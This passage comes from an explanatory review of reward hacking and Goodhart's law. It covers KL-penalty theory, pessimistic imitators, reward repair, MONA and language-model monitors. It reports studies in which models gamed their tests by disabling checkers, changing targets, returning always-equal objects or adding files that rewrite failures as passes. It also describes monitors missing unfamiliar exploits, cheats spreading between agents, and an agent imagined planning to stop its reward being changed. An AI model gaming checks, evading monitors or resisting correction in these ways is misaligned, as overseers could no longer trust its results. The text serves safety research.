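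Extremal Goodhart matters most here. A proxy may be correlated with a goal over the ordinary range, but the highest proxy scores lie outside that range, where the relationship can be completely different. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) warn in *Embedded Agency* that the change can be sharp, with little or no sign beforehand. Pan and colleagues' traffic agents, which suddenly stopped merging once their neural networks were large enough, fit this description.

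In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when a KL penalty can protect against errors of this kind. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The answer depends on how often the base policy produces very large errors. Roughly, a distribution has a light tail if the chance of a value above x falls at least exponentially fast as x grows, and a heavy tail if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

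Suppose the base policy produces an output with an error of t points with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. An agent that chooses such an output with probability 10/t gains 10 points of proxy reward on average. At t = 1,000, it does this 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it does this 0.001% of the time for the same gain, and the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, where the probability is e^(−t), the divergence is about 10 nats in both cases.

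Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy return under the base policy has a heavy tail, policies exist with arbitrarily high proxy return and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. If the true reward has a light tail, the true return of such policies stays close to the base policy's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the only failure is that optimisation doesn't improve the true return. The outcome could be worse if the true reward had a heavy tail on the harmful side, because the same theorem, applied to harm instead of proxy reward, implies that policies exist that do arbitrarily great harm at negligible KL divergence.

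The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that with an ordinary KL penalty, the proxy reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together, and the true reward may grow too. They consider the failure more likely when developers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to hold it at a target.

More hopefully, they also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. But independence is a strong condition, and it seems to fail in practice. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large errors, in both directions, on mediocre ones. The highest-scoring answers will then be mediocre ones that it overrated, even though its errors have light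 tails and average zero at every level of quality.

To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and searched for others with unusually high scores. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. The highest-scoring text from the search was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts, so it can't rule out rare, extreme errors.

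If these reward models are typical, heavy tails don't explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on the true reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error determines whether further optimisation is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account that doesn't assume the error is independent of the true reward.

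### Real networks are not ideal predictors

One reply to Cohen and colleagues is that nobody uses Solomonoff induction. A neural network doesn't weigh every possible program, so it may rule out behaviour that an ideal imitator would have to allow. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that networks can be too confident. They trained networks to imitate demonstrations of tasks such as opening a door with a robot hand. In situations unlike those demonstrated, the networks' uncertainty about the right action fell almost to zero, when it should have risen.

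This doesn't keep an agent close to people either, because in an unfamiliar situation the KL penalty becomes enormous and pulls the agent towards the network's arbitrary guess. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain further from its data, and the agents learned much better. But they were trying to make learning efficient, not to protect against a faulty reward. An imitator that is properly uncertain in situations missing from the record also loosens the penalty there, and an agent with a faulty proxy could exploit that.

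The reply weakens the theorem as a description of current systems, but it doesn't make the usual penalty trustworthy. It is also unclear how closely language models resemble ideal predictors. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), a theoretical account of how these models learn, assumes that some model in the class can approximate the Bayesian predictor. Cohen and colleagues argue that Solomonoff induction formalizes very careful, open-minded reasoning, so the problem could get worse as imitators improve. They conclude that developers who want a base policy for an agent should not aim for an ideal Bayesian imitator.

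### Other measures of distance

Another reply is to penalise rare actions more heavily, as the chi-squared bound of Laidlaw and colleagues does. Suppose an imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of switching to reward-maximising behaviour. A policy that always switches has a KL divergence from the imitator of 13.8 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about a million, so a chi-squared limit of 100 would rule it out. The same limit would still let the agent switch about 1% of the time, 10,000 times as often as the imitator. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that treated its whole life as one choice would switch at most once in 10,000 lives.

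These are large improvements, and they may be enough if harm at these rates is tolerable. But both methods multiply the probability the imitator assigns to an action, and that probability reflects the imitator's uncertainty rather than how often people take that action.

Some measures are much worse than KL, such as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. If this distance is limited to 0.1, an agent could pick C 10% of the time even if its base policy were the population's real behaviour, which never includes C. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the proxy. A limit on KL at least keeps an action's probability at zero if it is zero under the base policy, so they keep KL and change the imitator.

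### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes the replacement. Its imitator also weighs many hypotheses about how people behave, but it takes a set of leading hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, instead of averaging the predictions. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person to choose the action.

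The imitator in the three-strategy example could be the average of two hypotheses:

| Strategy | Hypothesis 1 (weight 95%) | Hypothesis 2 (weight 5%) | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.399 | 0.38 |
| C | 0 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0 |

The pessimistic imitator never picks C, and it asks for help 2% of the time. An agent that uses it as a base policy can still always pick B, with a KL divergence of 0.97 nats from the base policy, but any chance of picking C would make the divergence infinite.

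The general guarantee holds if the correct hypothesis is in the leading set, because the minimum then can't exceed the true probability that people take an action. An agent's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the people, so any limit on the first also limits the second. If people never do something, the agent never does it either. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

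A hypothesis counts as leading if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. If the correct hypothesis starts with weight w, the chance that it ever drops out of the leading set is at most α/w. The designers therefore need a small α, but a smaller α admits more hypotheses, which leads to more disagreement and more questions.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the questions become rarer over time. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

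|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

This limit is finite, so the imitator can't keep asking at a constant rate for ever, but the limit can be very high. With three actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, it is about 7 trillion, which would allow the imitator to ask at every step for trillions of steps.

The imitator did far better in a small simulation, where it learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It considered about half a million hypotheses about the agent it was replacing, one of which was correct, so the task was easier than imitating a real person. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. A client needed a restaurant on only about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help on roughly 4% of those steps.

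The guarantee depends on the correct hypothesis being in the class. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a person will always differ from the person. They also can't offer general advice on estimating w, which the designers need to set α.

There is also no known practical way to build the full pessimistic imitator. Cohen and colleagues call how to approximate it efficiently an open question, and they could not test it as a base policy for a language model. One option is to train several networks and have the system ask for help when they disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite an earlier experiment in which an imitator of this kind was more robust. But networks trained on the same record might all be overconfident in the same unfamiliar situation, as the robot imitators were. They would then agree, and the system would not ask for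 help when it should. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this method where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant hypotheses.

Even a perfect version would limit what the agent could achieve. Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not the best possible. The agent would avoid C even if it were worth +10. When the imitator asks for help, the person shows only what they would do themselves, so the agent learns about C only if the person already thinks of using it.

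## The view that new strategies must be judged as they appear

When the pessimistic imitator asks for help, a person shows it what they would do. The designers could instead let the agent try something new and ask people whether the result was good. In the three-strategy example, a person who saw what C does could tell whether it is worth −10 or +10, which nobody could work out from any amount of data about A and B.

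The case for this approach is that designers collect a record of observed behaviour before training, and training then changes what the agent does. A capable agent searches through many more strategies than any population has used, so a fixed record covers a smaller share of them as the agent gets better at searching. The agent's own attempts show which strategies it is starting to use, so people who judge those attempts don't have to predict every exploit in advance or spend time on strategies the agent never tries. They can also approve a new strategy that turns out to be good.

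### Training and judging together

The historical model is the system that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017. It repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts, and trains on the rewards that the current reward model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of short clips from the agent's recent behaviour.
3. People say which clip in each pair they prefer.
4. The program refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and the agent continues training on the new predictions.

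The steps run at the same time, so the agent doesn't wait for people to answer. To choose the clips, the program trains three reward models and gives priority to pairs for which their predictions differ. These differences are only a rough guide to what people should look at, because all three models can make the same mistake. In some tasks, this method worked worse than choosing at random.

People took three to five seconds per comparison, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward.

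Christiano and colleagues also tested what happens when all the comparisons are collected at the start of training. A program with access to the true score made these comparisons, so the judgements were sound. In the video game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, because the early clips did not cover what the agent would do later. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

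They asked people questions less often as training went on, roughly halving the rate each time the number of steps doubled. This saved effort, but people judged the agent least often when it was most skilled.

### Repairing a written reward

Learning a reward entirely from comparisons wastes what the designers already know. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from their proxy R̃ and learns a correction g:

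corrected reward = R̃(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

where s′ is the situation that follows. The correction starts at zero. In each round, the researchers train an agent on the corrected reward and collect complete runs from it and from a reference policy, such as an imitation of a few expert demonstrations. A judge compares the agent's runs with the reference runs, and a program refits g to all the comparisons so far.

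If the judge prefers one run but the proxy scores the other higher, g could raise the first score or lower the second. The method penalises changes to the preferred run's score, so g mostly lowers the other one. This suits proxies that overrate something, as the boat race's score overrated circling in the lagoon. If the proxy already ranks the pair correctly, the method penalises changes to both scores. The penalties fade over the rounds, so the comparisons can eventually outweigh them if the proxy has some other fault.

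In the three-strategy example, the first agent always picks C, because the proxy gives it 10. If C is really worth −10, the judge prefers the reference policy's A or B, and the correction lowers C's score until it falls below theirs. The next agent picks B. If C is really worth +10, the judge prefers C, the correction stays near zero, and the agent keeps using C. The method handles both cases correctly, but only after an agent has used C.

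The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent whose policy is unchanged from the previous round has a true return at least as high as the reference policy's. The proof uses regret, which here means the expected reward that a run loses by not making the best choices available.

The agent's policy is optimal under the corrected reward, so its runs have no regret under that reward and rank at least as high as any reference run. The agent behaved the same way in the previous round, so the judge has already compared these runs, and the corrected reward matches the judge's verdicts. If the judge always prefers the run with less true regret, the agent's runs can't have more true regret than the reference runs, and less regret on average means a higher true return.

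The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The judge must never make a mistake, and must compare every run the agent could produce with every run the reference policy could produce. The corrected reward must fit all of these verdicts, and training must find the best policy for it each time. The theorem doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing, and it offers no protection until the policy does.

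The researchers tested the method in the epidemic, insulin and traffic simulators and on a harder version of the tomato-watering grid. A program made the comparisons from the true reward, with random errors that the theorem doesn't allow. The corrected proxies produced agents that beat the reference policy in all four tasks. After two corrections, they also beat every alternative in three tasks and matched the best one in traffic, though these are averages over only three training runs.

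One alternative to reward repair was to train on the uncorrected proxy with the kind of occupancy penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend. It did worse, but the researchers had deliberately chosen weak reference policies, including one trained to water only some of the tomatoes. The comparison suggests that staying close to a reference policy helps little when that policy is poor, not that the method is worse in general. Reward repair depended less on the quality of the reference policy, and it did at least as well as the alternatives even with a randomly initialised one.

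### Approving each step in advance

In reward repair, the judge sees a complete run, including its results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) worry in *MONA* that an agent could spend several steps arranging results that look good. They call this multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps together to get the high return. Their method removes the incentive for it without requiring anyone to detect it.

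An agent trained with MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) ignores later rewards and learns to maximise only

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Training therefore doesn't reinforce a step just because it made a later exploit possible. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that the overseer expects to help.

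Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards, including later approval, but it still has an incentive to make the current step look better than it is.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, giving both methods the same rewards in each.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then write code that passes them | Very simple tests, and code that did badly on better tests | Lower score in training, but better code |
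| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Nationality affected the tone of the summary and, through it, the decision | Decisions about as accurate as possible without nationality |
| Push one of two boxes into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes | Pushed in one box |

In the programming task, part of the agent's reward depended on tests it wrote itself. Ordinary training rewarded the agent twice for writing an easy test, once because the test was correct and again when the agent's code passed it. MONA gave the test-writing step no credit for the second reward.

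In the artificial loan data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the agent given ordinary training almost never triggered it. But the penalty may not have taught the agent to hide anything. When the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty in one experiment, rewarding mentions of nationality, the results hardly changed. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

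*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed data that the original researchers had released from a neural-network version of the box task. With ordinary training, the agent gamed the reward in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

These results depend on how the overseer forms its estimate. In another version of the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and checking the result. The gaming returned, as the agent soon learned to write summaries that led the fixed model to use nationality. Approval has to reflect whether a step seems sensible to the overseer, not whether it led to a high reward.

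An overseer who can judge every step in this way may be hard to find. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the box task with networks trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best version produced no gaming, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of runs. The lack of gaming is weak evidence of safety, because the agent had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. It had barely learned the task, so it was unlikely to have learned an exploit.

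MONA also doesn't prevent gaming that takes only one step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such exploits are easier to spot, provided that designers make each step small enough to evaluate. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, since it may reduce performance and ordinary monitoring can still catch most gaming.

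### Exploits the judge has never met

All these methods need a judge, and a judge may not recognise a harmful strategy that is new to it. Several studies from 2026 measured this with language models as judges.

In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a small office task in which an agent matches orders with delivery records. The agent's score is the percentage of orders on its list that it has marked complete. The agent could game the score by removing difficult orders from the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work. The monitors' instructions included both exploits but not a third, which was to add extra orders to the list and complete those. This raises the percentage while required orders remain unfinished.

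Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most capable monitor in the study, caught all 10 scripted examples of the two named exploits. It caught none of the five examples of the third exploit, and none of 25 more in a follow-up test. It judged the first five examples 20 times in total, under several sets of instructions. In 16 of those judgements, it accurately described the extra work but classified the run as an unfinished task. One set of instructions defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress, but this made no difference.

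A smaller monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 25 examples in the follow-up test and none of 25 similar but honest runs, but its explanations described things that hadn't happened. When given more evidence about each run, it also flagged 15 of the honest ones. A simple program that checked for the two known exploits caught every case of both but had no rule for the third.

The study is small, and a person might also have excused the third exploit, because the extra work was genuine. The result is still a useful warning, because the better monitor described an action correctly but did not connect it with the effect on the score. A clearer view of the agent's behaviour would probably not have helped.

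In a larger test, *RH-Detect* trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to recognise reward hacking in examples from five sources, then tested it on a sixth. The table shows how often the model ranked a random hack above a random honest response. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

| Source left out of training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles with editable tests | 96.9% | 99.9% |
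| Code problems and literary questions | 74.5% | 98.4% |
| Prompts for studying deceptive shortcuts | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| METR's software and research tasks | 88.1% | 93.7% |
| Simulated sessions with coding agents | 71.6% | 74.2% |
| Short tasks with an exploitable scoring rule | 86.9% | 72.9% |

Training on known exploits improved the detector's performance on five of the six unfamiliar sources, though only slightly on three of those, and made it clearly worse on the sixth. It also sharply raised the detector's confidence in some of its wrong answers. When the researchers switched the examples from free text to multiple choice, or the reverse, the trained detector did no better than guessing.

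A new source isn't necessarily a new exploit, since several of the sources include code that simply returns the expected answers. The table therefore probably overstates how well such a detector would do on a strategy nobody had seen. Kezendirane cites another finding from 2026, that monitors trained on hacks researchers had prompted often missed hacks that emerged during reinforcement learning. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of detection during code generation, notes similar doubts about whether detectors still work when the agent changes, as it does throughout training.

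One reply from supporters of live judgement is that a judge doesn't have to recognise an exploit. In reward repair, the judge only has to say which of two runs went better, and someone can see that a patient is ill without knowing how the insulin policy gamed its reward. Comparison may also help detectors. According to Kezendirane, the best model detected 63% of hacks in a set of coding-agent sessions when it could compare sessions, and 45% when it judged each one alone.

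Farquhar and colleagues offer the other reply, which is to have the overseer approve only steps whose value it can see. An unfamiliar strategy then earns no extra approval, whether or not anyone recognises it as harmful. This is safer than relying on detection, but it also excludes unfamiliar strategies that are good. For example, top players at first took AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol for a blunder, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that an overseer would have approved it.

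### When the judge becomes the target

An agent can also exploit errors in the reward model. New judgements can correct these errors, as they did in the Atari games, but only if the judges can see that something is wrong. New judgements did not help with the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the general problem as co-adaptation. A judge gives the same score to many different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a convincing but invented one, and training favours whichever is easier to produce. If the judge then learns from the agent's new outputs but still cannot tell the two apart, further rounds stabilise the blind spot instead of removing it. Wang and colleagues argue that this is a particular risk when the judge is another language model, because the agent can learn to exploit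 that model's biases.

In the three-strategy example, suppose part of C's harm is hidden, so the judge values C at 8 when its true value is −10. The judge will prefer C to A and B in every round. Reward repair will leave the correction near zero, and the agent will settle on C. The theorem doesn't apply because the judge's preferences are wrong, and a thousand more comparisons would only increase the reward model's confidence in them.

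Farquhar and colleagues add that penalising an agent whenever a monitor catches it gaming can make matters worse, because the agent may learn to game in ways the monitor misses instead of learning not to game. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind. A developer can avoid the problem by using the monitor only to detect gaming and not as a reward, but then needs another way to stop the gaming.

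### Harm before the first judgement

People can judge an agent's behaviour only after it happens, and they see only a sample of it. If they judge one attempt in every hundred, chosen at random, the agent will use an exploit about a hundred times on average before anyone judges an attempt that uses it.

Whether this matters depends on the size of the harm. Suppose that the agent in the three-strategy example will make 1,000 choices and that a single trial reveals C's true value. If C is worth −10, the trial scores 16 points less than picking B. If C is worth +10, the agent gains four points over B on every choice, or 4,000 in total. The trial is worthwhile if the chance that C is good is more than about 0.4%. But if the bad value is −1,000,000 instead of −10, that chance would have to be above 99.6%.

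Agents that plan make the problem harder. An agent that learns only by trial and error usually reaches a harmful strategy through milder versions, which give people a chance to object. An agent that can predict the results of its actions may work out the whole strategy before trying any part of it. It might also predict that people would respond by changing its reward, and plan a way to prevent this.

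One remedy is to let the agent make its first attempts in a simulator, where they do no damage. All the reward repair experiments worked this way. But an exploit may depend on something the simulator leaves out, as the evolved radio depended on signals from nearby computers, and it would then first appear in the real world.

A developer can also have someone check each step before the agent takes it. The kind of approval Farquhar and colleagues describe suits this, because the overseer doesn't need to see the outcome. But the checks have to keep pace with the agent. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only after the agents had broken in. An overseer who checks steps in advance must also recognise the danger from the proposed action alone, and the monitor in Kezendirane's study missed the unfamiliar exploit even with a full log of the agent's actions.

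## Whether the exploits are really missing from the record

Kezendirane's monitor missed an exploit that its instructions had not described. Many exploits that language models use are better known. The text these models learn from includes programming manuals, stories of fraud and exam cheating, and research papers about reward hacking. Nobody in the three-strategy example used C, but a language model may have been trained on many descriptions of its own version of C.

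Suppose that C made up 1.2% of the record and that the imitator learned this rate. A policy that always picks C would then be 4.4 nats from the imitator, compared with 6.9 before. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would pick C 12% of the time, and one with q = 0.01 would always pick it. The quantilizer's guarantee would still limit harm to a multiple of the harm in the record, but the harm in the record would be much larger.

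A model recalls an exploit if its training data showed or described it, and discovers one if it finds it by trial and error during training. The difference matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model tries. If a model would produce some exploit once in a million attempts, a run of 100,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of including it. If reading about the exploit raises the rate to one in a thousand, the same run will include it about 100 times. Some cases fall in between, because a model can combine familiar facts into a trick that nobody has written down.

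### Cheating in the training examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model gets two Python files, one that states the problem and one that checks the answer, and it can edit both. It can write a correct expression, change the target to an easier one, or make the checking function always report success. The true reward can be computed with simple arithmetic, so the researchers could measure it exactly while keeping it out of training.

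They first trained eight language models directly on the proxy. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the proxy, while the other six got better at playing the game.

The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer, and about 1.2% of the solutions (fewer than 200) were gamed. The researchers had kept only solutions that passed the check, a common practice that discards honest failures but keeps every successful cheat. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B gamed the proxy in over 96% of final tests. Llama-3.1-8B almost never did, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

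Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were gamed. Models trained on a higher share of gamed examples generally started gaming earlier. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a gaming rate of about 80% with all three shares. Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% with the 5% share and about 45% to 52% with the larger shares. The share of gamed examples seems to matter more than their number, because the 100 gamed examples in the 5% set affected Llama-3.2-3B far more than the larger number in the first experiment did.

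Qwen2.5-3B had reached a gaming rate of about 60% with no examples. Honest examples may therefore have reduced its gaming, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

Removing every gamed example kept Qwen2.5-7B's gaming near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and its true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition tested. This is good evidence that the examples caused the gaming, but weaker evidence that removing them protects a model in general, because Qwen2.5-7B hadn't gamed the proxy without fine-tuning either. A harder test would use one of the two models that found an exploit on their own.

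The exploits also differed. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the check, as o4-mini had done in some of its solutions. Qwen2.5-3B always changed the target and never touched the checking file. It was trained without examples to copy, but its original training text was not cleaned, so it may still have recalled the general idea of making a problem easier.

Training on the number game also led Qwen2.5-7B to use a different exploit on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. In 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, the model had written the expected answers into its code or used a similar trick, up from 3% before any of this training. An automated judge labelled the solutions, and its agreement with people was only moderate to substantial. Still, removing one exploit from the examples may not be enough if a model learns from the others to look for more.

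### Exploits that models have only read about

A model can learn of an exploit without seeing anyone use it. In Anthropic's 2025 study of production training, MacDiarmid and colleagues told models about exploits in two ways, which *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes. In one, Anthropic put descriptions of the exploits in the prompt. In the other, it continued a model's training on synthetic documents that mentioned the exploits, such as invented news articles and blog posts. Anthropic mixed these documents with different amounts of ordinary text, then trained the models on its own programming tasks, where they learned to game the reward.

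Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models. They used about 70,000 synthetic documents without mixing in ordinary text, so the exploits were far more concentrated than in any normal record. The documents taught the models about the exploits but mostly didn't make them more likely to cheat before reinforcement learning, unless a prompt mildly encouraged it. Once training rewarded cheating, both Olmo models learned to cheat in every run. Neither GPT-OSS model did. This may be because the Olmo models started from checkpoints with no training as assistants, whereas OpenAI had already finished training the GPT-OSS models.

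When the prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them under most of the KL penalties tested. A stronger penalty made Olmo-32B more likely to reason as if it were solving the problem and then submit a cheat.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used similar methods to train four other models on 1,461 hard programming problems. The automated tester that ran each program left three exploits open. A program could stop the tester early with a signal that means success, return an object that compares as equal to any answer, or add a settings file that rewrites failures as passes. A stricter tester, which the models never trained on, blocked all three. The researchers counted a program as a cheat only if it contained one of these exploits, passed the first tester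 and failed the second.

In one set of runs, the prompt described the exploits and added one of five messages, ranging from a request to cheat to a warning that only dangerously misaligned systems would cheat. All four models learned to cheat under every message. The prohibitions delayed cheating, modestly reduced it, and changed what some models wrote about it. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B acknowledged the exploit in 97.7% of its cheats under a neutral prompt, but in none when told not to cheat.

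In the other set, the researchers left the exploits out of the prompt and taught the models about them with 49,152 synthetic documents. Cheating again emerged in all four. Every fact the documents were written to convey was either that an exploit was misaligned or about developers' worries over reward hacking. The record therefore contained both the exploits and clear disapproval of them, but training on the proxy made use of only the exploits.

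| Study | Where the models read about the exploits | Models that learned to game |
|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Prompt, with a request not to use them | 4 of 4, at most penalties |
| Golechha and colleagues | About 70,000 documents | 2 of 4 |
| Golechha and colleagues | Both | 4 of 4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Prompt, with any of five messages | 4 of 4 |
| Hu and colleagues | About 49,000 documents | 4 of 4 |

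Hu and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning without the documents. These models rarely passed even the gameable tester, so they had learned neither to solve the problems nor to cheat. Models that read the documents but had no reinforcement learning also rarely passed it. In this experiment, gaming the tester required both the knowledge in the documents and the reward from training.

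### Models that find exploits without being told

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, got a different result with the same three exploits. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on 3,200 programming problems and told it nothing about the tester's flaws. By the end of training, about 65% of its attempts passed the gameable tester while failing a complete tester.

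The researchers also tracked what the model understood about the tester. At each stage of training, they showed the model the same programs and asked whether each was correct, whether a limited tester would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the problem. Two other language models scored the answers. The model passed the researchers' threshold on the first question at about step 27, on the second at step 47 and on the third at step 103. Sustained cheating began at about step 164.

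This order suggests that the model learned how the scorer worked before exploiting it. But a sample of the model's reasoning includes an exploit as early as step 40, when the model thought that an object equal to everything was a correct answer. By step 140, it wrote that this did not solve the problem and submitted it anyway. The model may therefore have found the exploit by accident, earned a reward and only later understood why. The measurements show only that understanding came before frequent cheating.

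Cheating also varied with the size of the model:

| Parameters | Score for understanding the exploits | Gaming rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |

Beigi and colleagues call this pattern threshold-like, but three model sizes are too few to show where a threshold lies. In the number game, Qwen2.5-3B found an exploit by itself and the larger Qwen2.5-7B didn't, which is a reason to doubt a general threshold.

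It is unclear why Beigi and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model found the exploits when the one that Hu and colleagues trained without documents did not. Beigi and colleagues rewarded each test passed, whereas Hu and colleagues chose difficult problems and rewarded only a complete pass, which could leave a model with no reward to learn from. In another experiment without documents or hints, GPT-OSS-120B found exploits fairly easily in a varied set of programming environments. It even replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. GPT-OSS-120B is one of the two models that the synthetic documents had failed to make cheat, so the environment can matter more than extra knowledge.

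None of this proves that the models discovered the exploits in the strict sense. Before training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B themselves, Hu and colleagues gave it multiple-choice questions, and it identified all three exploits as cheating. Recognising an exploit in a list is easier than thinking of it, but the result suggests that ordinary training text contains the idea, or at least enough to work it out.

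### Agents with nothing to recall

The clearest evidence that agents can discover exploits for themselves comes from those that never learned from people. The program that found the overflow bug in the carrier-landing simulator had no record to draw on, and neither did the evolved circuit that picked up radio signals. An agent doesn't need a description of an exploit if optimisation can find it by trial and error, so a record free of exploits can't guarantee that the agent won't use one.

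It is less certain how far this applies to language models. An evolutionary algorithm can make very many attempts that each take little compute, and in many simulators a small random change is still a meaningful action, whereas random changes to a computer program usually break it. A language model needs prior knowledge to write anything that runs, and the same knowledge makes some exploits easy to find. Both kinds of evidence fit a simple account in which the record affects how soon an agent finds an exploit, and the amount and kind of search determine whether it finds one at all.

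Discovered exploits can also enter the record. o4-mini's cheats became training examples for other models, and Hu and colleagues found that exploits can spread without further training. They gave new models ten programs that an agent that had learned to cheat had written for other problems, and described them as teammates' solutions that had passed the tester. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 84.9% of its own submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

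They also worked out when an exploit should spread along a chain of agents that each see k programs by the one before. Let x be the share of passing programs that cheat, and suppose that x is small. An agent then sees exactly one cheat with a probability of about kx. If it copies the exploit with probability θ after seeing one, about kxθ of its attempts will be successful cheats. If it passes honestly with probability u, the next agent's share of cheats will be about

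x′ ≈ (kθ/u) · x

For example, with k = 5 and θ = 0.1, the share doubles at each step if agents solve 25% of the problems honestly, but shrinks if they solve 80% honestly. In the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across the full set of problems. On hard problems, however, some exploits persisted after the original cheat had left the chain. One of these became more common in Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains as the comments defending it grew more persuasive. An exploit missing from the record today may therefore appear once agents start learning from one another's work.

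### What this means for each approach

These results count most against the KL penalty, the usual way of keeping a model close to observed behaviour. Hu and colleagues included one in their runs with documents, but it measured distance from a model that already knew the exploits, and all four models learned to cheat. The approach works better if developers can first remove the cheating from the record. But to do that they have to recognise it, which takes the kind of judgement that staying close to observed behaviour was supposed to make unnecessary.

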